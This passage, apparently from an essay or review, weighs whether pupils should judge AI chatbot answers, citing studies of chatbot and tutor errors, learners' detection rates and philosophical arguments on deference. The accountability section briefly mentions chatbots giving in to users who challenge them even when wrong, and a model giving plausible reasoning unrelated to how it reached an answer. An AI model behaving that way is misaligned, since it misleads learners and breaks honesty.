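These rates are illustrative rather than measured, and the model simplifies in several ways. Most importantly, it keeps q constant across questions, whether the AI was right or wrong. In practice, pupils may well struggle with the same questions that the chatbot gets wrong. If q drops to 0.3 after a wrong AI answer and stays at 0.6 after a right one, the break-even point for the ordinary check falls from 88 to 79 percent. A pupil may also reject a right answer because they misunderstand the topic, in which case their replacement is likely to be wrong.

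The model also keeps d and f fixed as the AI improves. But a learner who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks may stop looking for one, and the errors that remain in a strong system may be harder to spot.

It also assumes that the learner replaces every rejected answer alone. If the learner could take rejected answers to a teacher who always got them right, q would be 1 and no right answer would be replaced with a wrong one. Even the ordinary check would then raise accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent. This would take up the teacher's time, since the learner would bring in about ten of every 100 answers, and only about one in twenty of those would be wrong.

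Finally, the model includes only the number of right answers, not how much the pupil learns. A pupil who changes a few right answers to wrong ones while practising algebra may still do better on the next test.

### How often current systems get answers wrong

The AI's accuracy depends heavily on the system and the question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that the same five models would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row, an average of 85.8 percent of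 the time.

A teacher who tries a question once and gets a good answer therefore can't assume that all thirty pupils will get one. Asking again can also fail to reveal an error. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. On those questions, a pupil who asked again would get another wrong answer. A second chatbot may not help either, because different models often failed on the same variant. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same puzzle.

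Small, fast models did much worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7 percent of the time on a single try, compared with 97.8 percent for the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra. With the ordinary check from the table, a learner would raise the small model's accuracy to about 75 percent and lower the leader's to about 94.5 percent. Advice to "check everything" could therefore help a class that uses a small model and hurt one that uses the leading model, unless the pupils have a good test. More capable checkers would also do better. People in the study answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, after the researchers had removed those that too many people missed. With q at 0.9, even the ordinary check would improve accuracy for models that are right less than about 98 percent of the time.

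These figures don't measure everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People found the image questions easiest and did worst on logic and arithmetic, where the models were strongest. So a pupil may be better able to notice when a chatbot misreads a graph than when it mishandles an equation.

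Many of the errors would be hard to notice on plausibility alone, because in 40 percent of the failures the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Tone is also a poor guide, since OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 7 percent of their failures, Google's in 14 percent and Anthropic's in 39 percent. The researchers didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right. The smaller models sometimes worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer, which a pupil could easily spot by comparing the last two lines.

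*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 900 conversations from real courses between adult users, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that college educators had set up. The educators wrote the chatbots' instructions, but the replies went straight to users without a teacher checking them. About 10.1 percent of the conversations contained incorrect content. The error rate per reply must be lower, since a typical conversation had seven messages. A language model did most of the labelling, after the researchers had checked it against their own labels for 45 conversations.

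A more common fault was skipping a step the instructions required, which the chatbot did in 53.8 percent of conversations. A student would find this very hard to detect, because without seeing the instructions they can't know that the chatbot should have asked for a first attempt before explaining anything.

Liu and colleagues then added further instructions to ten of the chatbots, telling them among other things to ground their claims in evidence and check their reasoning. They randomly assigned 200 college students, who played the part of the intended users, to the original or modified versions. The share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3 to 2.1 percent. Reducing errors at the source also avoids the risk that learners who are asked to catch errors will reject correct answers. However, the modified chatbots gave answers away too early in 9.8 percent of conversations,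 compared with 6.0 percent for the originals.

### Wrong answers and wrong diagnoses

A chatbot can correctly find that x = 6 and still misjudge a pupil's working. It may miss an error, invent one, or point to the wrong line. These wrong diagnoses call for a different kind of check, because the pupil has to test the chatbot's comment against their own work, which presumably looked right to them when they wrote it. If a pupil wrongly writes x = 14/3 and the chatbot approves, the pupil has even less reason to doubt the answer than if the chatbot had produced it. Substituting 14/3 into the equation would still expose the error, but only if the pupil thought to try it.

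A model can give a wrong diagnosis of a student's answer even when it is given the correct solution. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined 2,389 feedback messages that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. The model received the correct solutions along with the students' answers, yet 7 percent of its messages contained an error. About 11 percent of the messages on wrong answers, where students most needed help, contained an error, compared with under 3 percent of the messages on right answers. The exam took place in January 2024 with a model from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

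In one error that Herklotz and colleagues found, ten students correctly wrote that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, and the model marked them wrong because the answer was "30 cents". Most students could spot this mistake. In another question, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but the model explained it as the number of children. A first-year student could easily believe this and repeat the mistake in the real exam. The detection rate probably differs greatly between these two errors, so a single value of d hides that difference.

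Newer models have also had trouble with diagnosis. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models released in 2025 about 2,000 images of real pupils' handwritten maths and asked questions about each one. The models did worst on questions about whether the work was correct and what errors it contained. On yes-or-no questions of this type, some scored barely better than chance. All 11 were also worse at describing work when it contained errors.

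One reason may be that the models tend to describe a correct solution even when the pupil's work is wrong. One pupil drew 12 squares to stand for cups of red paint, but a model reported 9, the number in a correct solution. Among four models that the researchers studied more closely, roughly 30 to 35 percent of the wrong descriptions of faulty work matched what pupils with correct work had done. The gap remained after a researcher neatly redrew a sample of the images, so poor handwriting was not the main cause. Being good at solving problems may even encourage this mistake, since a strong solver can work out what the page ought to show.

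An AI tutor in a classroom can often miss learners' errors. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) watched 23 German children aged 9 to 13 work on tasks in Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. The tutor was a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could see the child's screen. It missed an error in the child's program in 371 of the 603 turns in which there was an error to discuss (61.5 percent). Across all 1,170 turns about the tasks, it missed an error in 31.7 percent and invented one in 4.1 percent.

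Besides making wrong diagnoses, the tutor made a central factual error in 17.0 percent of turns and gave a wrong instruction in 19.7 percent. A turn could also be factually correct but miss the problem, for instance when the tutor praised a change to the step size and ignored a misplaced block. Counting only false statements would have overlooked such turns. Nine of the 23 children agreed that the tutor's answers were always correct, although a video had warned them that it could make mistakes.

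The same tutor had done far better in an earlier pilot, where an adult described one planted error at a time in a quiet room and the tutor missed it in 15.7 percent of the relevant turns. The children interrupted and gave short replies, often just "yes". Jacobs and colleagues could not tell whether the extra failures came from the speech, the screen images or something else. The percentages also count turns, so an error the tutor kept missing could be counted several times. The model dates from December 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, a trial run by a competent adult can overstate how well a tutor will diagnose children's work.

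The *EduWild* conversations contained fewer such failures, with missed errors and invented errors each appearing in no more than a tenth of them. But fewer than a quarter of those chatbots were mainly for learning. Most gave information or helped with tasks, and a question such as when an essay is due contains no error for the chatbot to miss.

In Scratch, children can run the program and see whether the cat walks in a square, a test that doesn't depend on the tutor. Like substitution, this test shows that something is wrong but not where.

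Neither test helps when the result is right but the reasoning is wrong. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and making the result negative "since there are negatives". This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule gives a negative answer for (−5) − (−8), which is 3. Imran and Bulathwela tested several models on real answers from Eedi, a mathematics platform. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, catching 83.6 percent of the 61 correct answers with flawed reasoning and passing 94.0 percent of the answers with sound reasoning.

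Right answers with flawed reasoning made up only 1.6 percent of the data, so at those rates the model would raise about 4.3 false alarms for every flaw it caught. The same problem arises for a pupil who checks a very accurate chatbot, because when faults are rare, even a small false-rejection rate produces more false alarms than real catches. A pupil whose method the model flags should therefore not assume that the method is wrong. They can try it on another pair of numbers, such as (−5) − (−8), and check the result on a number line.

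## Arguments for and against keeping learners as judges

A pupil who checks a very accurate chatbot's answers can end up with more wrong answers than one who copies them. A school that still wants pupils to judge AI answers therefore needs a reason besides accuracy. Advocates give four reasons, only some of which assume that AI makes mistakes. They say that pupils come to understand a subject by judging claims about it, and that people who never judge claims cannot later tell good sources from bad. They also say that an AI system cannot be held responsible for its claims, so a person must be, and that one purpose of education is to produce citizens who can assess claims.

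### Judging as a way to understand

The argument from understanding is that a lesson on brackets aims at understanding, which pupils reach by weighing claims against reasons, for instance by testing an answer or finding the line where it goes wrong. On this view, if a chatbot or tutor does the weighing instead, the pupil doesn't gain that understanding.

*Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, uses Elgin's account of agency to argue that someone who receives a verified conclusion from a system has not exercised their own agency, even if the conclusion is accurate. Pupils may not notice this loss of agency, since Yan and Gašević cite studies in which learners felt well supported by AI while reasoning less deeply.

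The best-known objection comes from Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. They start from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about now. It can hold about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and loses almost all of them within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them. The limit may be two or three when the person has to work with the items as well as remember them.

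These limits don't apply to material a person already has in long-term memory. After a brief look at a chessboard, experts can reproduce a position from a real game far better than novices because they recognise patterns stored over years of play. They have no such advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A novice has few stored patterns and must search for a solution, which fills working memory and leaves little room for learning. Kirschner and colleagues point out that people can search for a long time and retain almost nothing.

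For a pupil new to algebra, checking x = 14/3 could take up all their working memory and teach them nothing about brackets. A worked example that explains each step would spare them that effort.

Kirschner and colleagues agree that learners construct their own knowledge, but say they do it better with full information than with partial. They also argue that the way an expert works in a field is not necessarily a good way to learn it. This directly challenges the science educators who want students to investigate as scientists do.

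Researchers still disagree about this. In *Let's talk evidence*, de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues (2023) argued for combining inquiry with direct instruction. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, they acknowledged that the research doesn't clearly show inquiry to be superior. Sweller, Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues then published a rebuttal.

Much of this dispute is about how much help learners should get, and they can have help when judging an AI answer. A teacher can explain brackets and demonstrate substitution before handing out a chatbot's solution for pupils to test. Kirschner and colleagues also say that the advantage of guidance fades once learners know enough to guide themselves. Their objection is strong when a beginner faces an unreviewed chatbot alone, but much weaker when the pupil has already had the lesson.

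Even if the objection holds, judging may still add something that reading a worked solution doesn't. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites a large study in support. In that study, AI designs that made learners reflect prepared them better for later work without AI than direct AI feedback did.

### Relying on people who know more

Adults depend on doctors, journalists, mechanics and now AI systems, and some of these sources are bad. If telling good sources from bad ones takes practice, a person who has always accepted the answer on the screen will not have learned to do it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. This suggests that scrutiny is useful, but it does not show that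 people learn it at school.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) doubts that thinking for oneself is always the responsible course. He lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that such a belief is rational if he has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it.

Even scientists depend on each other this way. One of Hardwig's examples is a 99-author physics paper reporting measurements of short-lived particles. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and about 50 more collecting data, so nobody could have checked the whole result alone. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached.

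Hardwig argues that a layperson who tried to think independently about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up on their illness. A pupil who overrules a chatbot that is much better at algebra seems to be making the same mistake.

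Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts is about what a person should believe today. A pupil can believe the chatbot's answer and still have good reason to practise testing it, because the pupil, unlike a patient who wants to get well, is supposed to be learning algebra. Hardwig also accepts that people can choose where to be independent, and that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* defends independent judgement as an ideal for experts. Schools don't know which 12-year-olds will become doctors or statisticians, which is a reason to give all of them some practice.

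Hardwig's layperson also has to make a judgement, but about the expert instead of the claim. They need good reasons to think that the expert knows the subject.

### How a novice can judge an expert

It is not obvious that a novice can judge an AI's answers. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake one. Plato's *Meno* contains a related puzzle about how anyone could recognise an answer they didn't already know. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the doctor problem by imagining a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. The novice might consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, and their qualifications, standing, interests and track records.

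Novices struggle to judge between two experts by their arguments because they often can't tell whether the premises are true. They may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, which Goldman counts as a modest sign of expertise. Quick, smooth delivery is a weaker sign because people can be coached to sound confident, and it is weaker still with a chatbot.

Agreement among experts helps a learner judge an answer only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. If a thousand followers simply repeat a guru's opinion, they add no evidence for it. Similarly, a pupil who asks three chatbots that share a weakness can't rely on their agreement.

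A source's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Knowing who funds a chatbot might help a pupil judge its advice on which phone to buy, but it won't help them judge its solution to an equation.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Today only someone with special knowledge can say whether that is true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check. If a person's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has expertise without having to learn the subject.

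A pupil who can't yet solve equations can still test a chatbot by substituting twenty of its solutions into the original equations and counting how many work. The count is only a rough guide to later answers of the same kind, because a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten would still get twenty in a row right about 12 percent of the time. A good record on equations is also weak evidence of how well the chatbot reads graphs, and the record goes out of date when the company replaces the model.

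Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed" and ends by asking what kind of education would make novices better at appraising experts. Practice in checking algebra may not be enough, because substituting a solution back into an equation doesn't help someone choose a doctor, and a person needs to know some medicine to tell whether two doctors reached their views independently. The weakest premise in this argument is that practice in judging answers in one subject carries over to judging sources in another.

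### Who answers for an AI's claims

If a textbook gives the wrong year for the Treaty of Versailles, a pupil can ask the teacher to defend it, the teacher can check the evidence, and the publisher's reputation may suffer. Michael Rowe's online note *Epistemic accountability* calls these three safeguards interrogability, traceability and reputational cost, and argues that generative AI lacks all of them. Chatbots tend to agree with a user who challenges them, even when the user is wrong, and they have often invented references. A system faces no consequences for a mistake, and the learner has no track record to judge it by.

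Some of this is less true than it was. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that recent research tools compare several sources and recheck their work when the findings conflict. A pupil can also keep a record for a particular chatbot, as in the substitution example, and a company whose chatbot is often wrong can lose customers.

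Marchal and colleagues want developers to go further and build AI systems that can, on request, give the evidence for a claim, explain how they weighed conflicting evidence, and state what would show the claim to be false. The explanation would also have to reflect how the system reached its answer. They cite research in which a model gave plausible written reasoning for an answer it had reached in some other way. A pupil who asks such a model "Why?" may get a good explanation that has little to do with how the model produced the answer. Rowe leaves open whether better design can make these safeguards reliable enough.

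Philosophers also disagree about whether AI can have the standing of an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even a highly accurate system lacks genuine expertise, and that people are not obliged to rely on its predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar argument that an AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. Neither position settles who should check a pupil's homework, because a pupil with no duty to believe a chatbot could still leave the checking to a teacher.

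The main problem with using accountability as an argument for learner judgement is that it supports a teacher-in-the-loop arrangement more strongly than a learner-in-the-loop one. If an AI system can't answer for its claims, some person or organisation should, and this could be the teacher, the school that chose the tool or the company that sells it. Pupils are poorly placed to do it because they know the least about the subject and can't correct the model. They can fairly be asked to answer for the work they hand in, but teachers, schools and companies are better able to deal with the AI's errors. The argument does apply to a pupil who uses a chatbot alone at home, since nobody else is there to check its answers.

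### Citizens who can assess claims

Voters have to assess claims from politicians, companies and campaigners, and many people think schools should teach students to do this whether or not it raises their marks. Jose, Cleetus and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic authority and generative AI in learning spaces*, call restoring students' epistemic agency a democratic duty. They imagine a student who asks ChatGPT for help with a position paper on climate justice. The reply frames the issue around policy reform and individual behaviour, and the student takes this to be the normal way to think about it. Every sentence in the reply could be true, so to judge it well the student has to ask what it leaves out.

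This is an opinion article, and the example is invented. Marchal and colleagues describe a similar risk on a larger scale. If most people rely on systems with similar training data and objectives, they may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way.

Marchal and colleagues also suggest that AI could do some of a citizen's checking. It might point out a fallacy in a political speech, or suggest questions for a lawyer whose advice seems self-serving. If it did this well, citizens might have less need to judge for themselves. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* warns against treating AI as a superior go-between for citizens and knowledge, and favours a system in which human intermediaries contest each other's claims. Such a system needs people who can contest claims.

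Hardwig's objection applies here too, because hardly any voters can assess a climate model, and most would do better to trust climate scientists. But voters also decide things that no model can settle, such as how much to spend now to prevent damage later, and they have to decide which experts to trust. According to a paper published by the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, expertise both enables and undermines democracy. Citizens need experts in order to be well informed, but they give up part of their say if they only defer to them.

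People who value informed citizens for their own sake can justify that aim without a trial, but they still need evidence that judging chatbot answers serves it better than debating or reading newspapers critically. The aim also doesn't require pupils to judge every answer, and a few well-chosen lessons in history and science might do more for it than a year of checking equations.

### When the AI is almost always right

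*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the strictest case for deferring, which it calls AI Preemptionism. On this view, if a system is reliably better than you at some kind of question, you should replace your own reasons with its answer, because giving your own view some weight would only bring in your errors. The earlier accuracy calculation supports this for a pupil who has only an ordinary check.

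Lange rejects the view for three reasons. Users may wrongly assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. They may struggle to notice its faults if it also shapes most of what they read. And if the system gives an answer without reasons, they lose their own grounds for belief and get no new ones. The first two reasons apply only if the AI is sometimes wrong. The third is less of a problem with a chatbot that explains its answers, if the explanation is sound and the pupil can follow it.

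Everyday use of a highly accurate chatbot is also poor practice for catching errors. A pupil who gets 30 answers a week from a chatbot that is right 99 percent of the time will meet a mistake about once every three weeks. Unless the pupil's checking is unusually accurate, most of the answers they reject will be correct. A teacher who wants pupils to learn from faulty answers would have to provide those answers.

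As AI improves, there is less reason for pupils to act as a safety check. Accountability still matters, but there are fewer mistakes for anyone to answer for. People also have less need to judge whether the AI is a good source. They still need to judge advertisers and campaigners, unless they can rely on the AI to do that too. Even then, someone who can judge the AI's answers using independent evidence has to establish that it deserves this trust.

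The argument from understanding holds even if AI makes no errors, because learners who take a correct answer on trust don't come to understand it. The citizenship argument also holds in part, because an accurate reply can still leave out a point of view, and accuracy doesn't settle what people should value.

The pupil's task changes as chatbots become more accurate. A pupil using a weak chatbot asks whether the answer is right and may overrule it. If the chatbot is nearly perfect, it makes more sense to ask why the answer is right, and to treat a failed check as probably the pupil's own mistake. The pupil still weighs reasons and can explain the result, but seldom has cause to reject an answer. There is therefore still a good case for making pupils test and explain the answers of highly accurate AI, but a much weaker case for giving them the final say.

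### Judging when to rely on AI

A middle position is that learners should decide when to rely on AI and need not judge every answer. Lange, for example, proposes that users should normally defer to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, but hold back when the question is outside the area where people have tested the system, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable source disagrees, or when they know something that the system probably didn't consider. A pupil might hold back because the textbook gives another date, or because they measured a table themselves and the chatbot had only a photograph of it.

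Lange expects this to maintain people's skills, since they must stay alert for such signs, but that seems optimistic. A pupil who defers whenever nothing looks wrong may do very little thinking, and someone must already have been checking a system to discover that it keeps making the same error.

A simpler rule is to check an answer only when a reliable test is available, since the pupil then doesn't need to know how accurate the chatbot is on each question. Suppose a chatbot is right 97 percent of the time, and a pupil has a reliable test, such as substitution, for 40 of every 100 questions and only an ordinary check for the other 60. With the illustrative rates used earlier, checking every answer would lower accuracy to about 95.7 percent, while checking only those 40 would raise it to about 97.5 percent.

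Learners may also check answers more carefully if they have fewer to check. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that researchers and educators who face a growing volume of AI output may become overloaded and start approving it without thinking. The warning isn't about pupils, but a pupil with forty answers to check in one evening could easily do the same.

Which parts of an AI answer learners judge should depend on what the lesson is meant to teach. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* distinguishes handing routine work to AI from handing over the thinking a person must do to learn. A pupil learning to write equations from a word problem about foreign money can take the exchange rate from the chatbot, but should judge the equation. In an economics lesson, the same pupil might need to ask where the exchange rate came from.

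However, learners may choose badly what to delegate to AI. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that even students who stay involved in their writing hand over some of the critical thinking, including forming an opinion. It explores a layer of prompts outside the main AI tool that would help learners decide what to delegate. Beginners also know least about which parts of a task matter. The teacher could reasonably decide at first what pupils must judge, then hand over that decision as they learn the subject. This fits what Kirschner and colleagues say about guidance.

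### Evidence that would test the premises

Experiments can test all the premises except those about who ought to be responsible for an AI's mistakes and how much a school should value citizenship. To test whether judging AI answers improves understanding, researchers should compare it with studying correct worked solutions, the alternative Kirschner and colleagues recommend. They should also report results separately for beginners and for pupils who have already had the lesson, because the guidance objection predicts that judging will hold back beginners most.

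| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging AI answers adds to understanding | Pupils who judged answers do better on a later unassisted test than pupils who studied worked solutions | They do no better, even when they had already had the lesson |
| Practice at judging carries over to new sources | After a term of practice, pupils are better at picking the more reliable of two sources in an unfamiliar subject | They improve only in the subject they practised |
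| AI systems lack the safeguards of a teacher or textbook | Under challenge, chatbots abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones, and their references often fail to support their claims | They defend right answers, correct wrong ones and cite sources that support their claims |
| Judging AI answers at school prepares citizens | Years later, former pupils are better than similar adults at separating sound public claims from unsound ones | They do no better, or they reject more claims of both kinds |
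| Learners can decide when to rely on AI | They check more often when the AI is wrong, or when the answer concerns what they are meant to learn | Their checking follows neither pattern, or they stop checking altogether |

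## How often learners notice AI errors

Having learners judge AI answers controls errors only if the learners notice them. Researchers measure this by showing learners answers that contain known errors. Some researchers plant the errors, and others use natural errors, meaning mistakes a model made without being asked to. The share of wrong answers that learners catch ranges from about 15 percent in one study to over 90 percent in another. Much of the difference seems to come from how much the learners knew and whether they had to judge every answer.

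### Errors that learners meet while working

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make factual errors about the topic being studied. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site like an online course. They could ask the chatbot anything, and they could also use an online textbook and web search. They could report a problem with any reply by clicking a button under it, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

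Even so, the learners had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from the institute where Li teaches. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues found that undetected errors also harmed learning outcomes and learners' self-efficacy, or confidence in their own ability.

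Some learners may have doubted a reply without pressing the button, so 15 percent could understate how many errors they noticed. But their practice scores would probably have been higher if they had silently caught most of the errors. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

Learners missed errors because of two habits. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This fails for beginners, who have little knowledge to compare a reply with, and for anyone who already believes the same error. Others assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, especially on a new topic, and didn't check at all. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

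Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice scores dropped most among women and among learners who knew less about the subject. Prior knowledge can protect learners even from errors they don't report, because they may solve the problem their own way.

Students also accept most flawed advice about their own writing. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for analysing educational data. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions, four of which the researchers had designed to be flawed. One relied on an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, and a third misinterpreted the possible results. The fourth advised putting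 the hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a proposal.

Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion rejected 35 percent of the flawed ones and 19 percent of the sound ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but still accepted most of the flawed suggestions. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted fewer of them.

An older study, *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), had a similar result with a much weaker chatbot. University students used ChatGPT 3.5 to work on difficult physics problems and rated its replies as good, neutral or bad. Physicists judged about 22 percent of the replies correct. The students accepted 91 percent of the correct replies but also 57 percent of the wrong ones. These percentages apparently exclude replies the students rated neutral.

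### When much of the feedback is wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues tested the effects of incorrect AI feedback in a preregistered trial. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave each learner twelve mathematics problems. One group received only correct feedback, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received only wrong feedback, and the control group received no feedback.

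Learners rated feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. Those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. These ratings show that learners noticed a problem, but not how many individual errors they would have rejected.

Learners who received only wrong feedback improved more from the first test to the second than learners who received none. They also spent longer on the problems and felt more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. The group with half-wrong feedback made no significant gain. Perhaps errors are easier to notice when all the feedback is wrong than when only half of it is, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

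This result seems to conflict with the harm Li and colleagues found, but the effect may depend on the kind of error. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues gave some learners AI explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. Those learners gained more than learners who saw only the correct answer, but less than those who saw correct explanations. An explanation with an arithmetic slip can still demonstrate a useful method, whereas a false statement about a concept is more dangerous. Herklotz and colleagues, who studied AI feedback on a statistics exam, warn that convincing but wrong explanations can "silently" introduce mistaken ideas.

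### When learners must give a verdict

Learners catch far more errors when they have to judge every answer. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) surveyed 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice problems with GPT-5.1's answers and brief reasons. Two of the answers were wrong. GPT-5.1 had made these errors itself, and it repeated them in most of 100 trials. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and how confident they were.

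The students rejected wrong solutions 70 times out of 76 (92 percent). They also rejected correct solutions 16 times out of 76 (21 percent), and 12 of those 16 rejections were on a single question about electricity and magnetism. One sentence in the paper describes the students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the paper's counts show the opposite.

Most students reported high confidence in their verdicts whether they were right or wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Students who used AI more often gave fewer correct verdicts, with a correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy at detecting errors. However, 16 of the 22 incorrect verdicts were rejections of correct solutions, so frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. The survey had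 only four questions and 38 students, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

Younger children can also do well at this task. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took Pepper, a humanoid robot, into an English primary school, where 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5 (roughly ages 7 to 10) answered 20 questions from the Year 3 mathematics curriculum. After the pupils wrote down their answer to each question, Pepper read out an answer from GPT-3.5, and the pupils rated it on a row of five faces. Half of Pepper's answers contained an error.

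The pupils identified 72 percent of the wrong answers. Of the correct answers, they rated 76.5 percent as correct and about 17 percent as wrong, and were undecided about the rest. Pupils who had solved the problem correctly recognised a wrong answer from Pepper 81 percent of the time. For pupils who had got the problem wrong, the figure was about 64 percent, calculated from the study's counts.

Partly correct answers, such as a correct result with a faulty explanation, were harder to judge. Pupils rated 44 percent of these as correct and 35 percent as wrong. Having their own answer to compare with Pepper's also helped pupils spot errors. They soon learned that Pepper made mistakes, because it apologised and gave the right answer whenever it was wrong, and this helped too. A child who asks a chatbot for help before trying the problem has neither advantage.

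### Ignoring good advice

Students also lose marks by ignoring a chatbot that is right. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied 315 conversations between 182 Johns Hopkins University students and ChatGPT-4 in autumn 2023. The students were taking short quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health, and few had much experience with the tool.

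In 46 conversations, a student ignored correct, relevant advice and then answered the question wrongly, compared with only 13 in which a student followed factually wrong advice and answered wrongly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these students did not over-rely on AI.

Students ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, but they also had far more opportunities to do so. ChatGPT gave correct, relevant advice in 212 conversations and factually wrong advice in 56. Students ignored the good advice and failed in 22 percent of the 212, and followed the bad advice and failed in 23 percent of the 56. Overall, they followed 62 percent of the good advice and 54 percent of the bad, so they did not distinguish well between the two.

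These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o judged whether ChatGPT was correct and whether the student had followed its advice. On a sample, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels more than 85 percent of the time. In 17 of the 30 conversations where students followed wrong advice, they still reached the right answer, perhaps because the error didn't affect the part they used.

In another 66 conversations, students followed correct advice and still got the question wrong. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and the chatbot correctly gave it as heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they had not converted the temperature from Celsius to kelvin.

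*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same difference between counts and rates in an experiment with other participants. The AI's advice was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, but they overrode a larger share of the wrong advice (about 39 percent) than of the correct advice (about 28 percent).

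The table compares the studies that give both rates for students. It leaves out the statistics chatbot study because users could notice an error without reporting it.

| Study | What students did | Detection rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Accepted or rejected suggestions for their own writing | 35% | 19% |
| *Unreflected Acceptance* | Rated replies while solving physics problems | 43% | 9% |
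| Zheng and colleagues | Followed or ignored advice during a quiz | 46% | 38% |
| Helal and colleagues | Solved each problem, then rated the robot's answer | 72% | 17% |
| Deutsch and Oca | Judged four finished solutions | 92% | 21% |

The two highest detection rates come from studies in which judging the answer was the main task. In the other three, students were also trying to finish a piece of work. The studies also differ in subject, student age and type of error, so this comparison can't show that the task caused the difference. Ignoring advice in a quiz is weaker evidence of detection than calling an answer wrong, because a student may ignore advice without judging it.

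### Knowledge, fluency and effort

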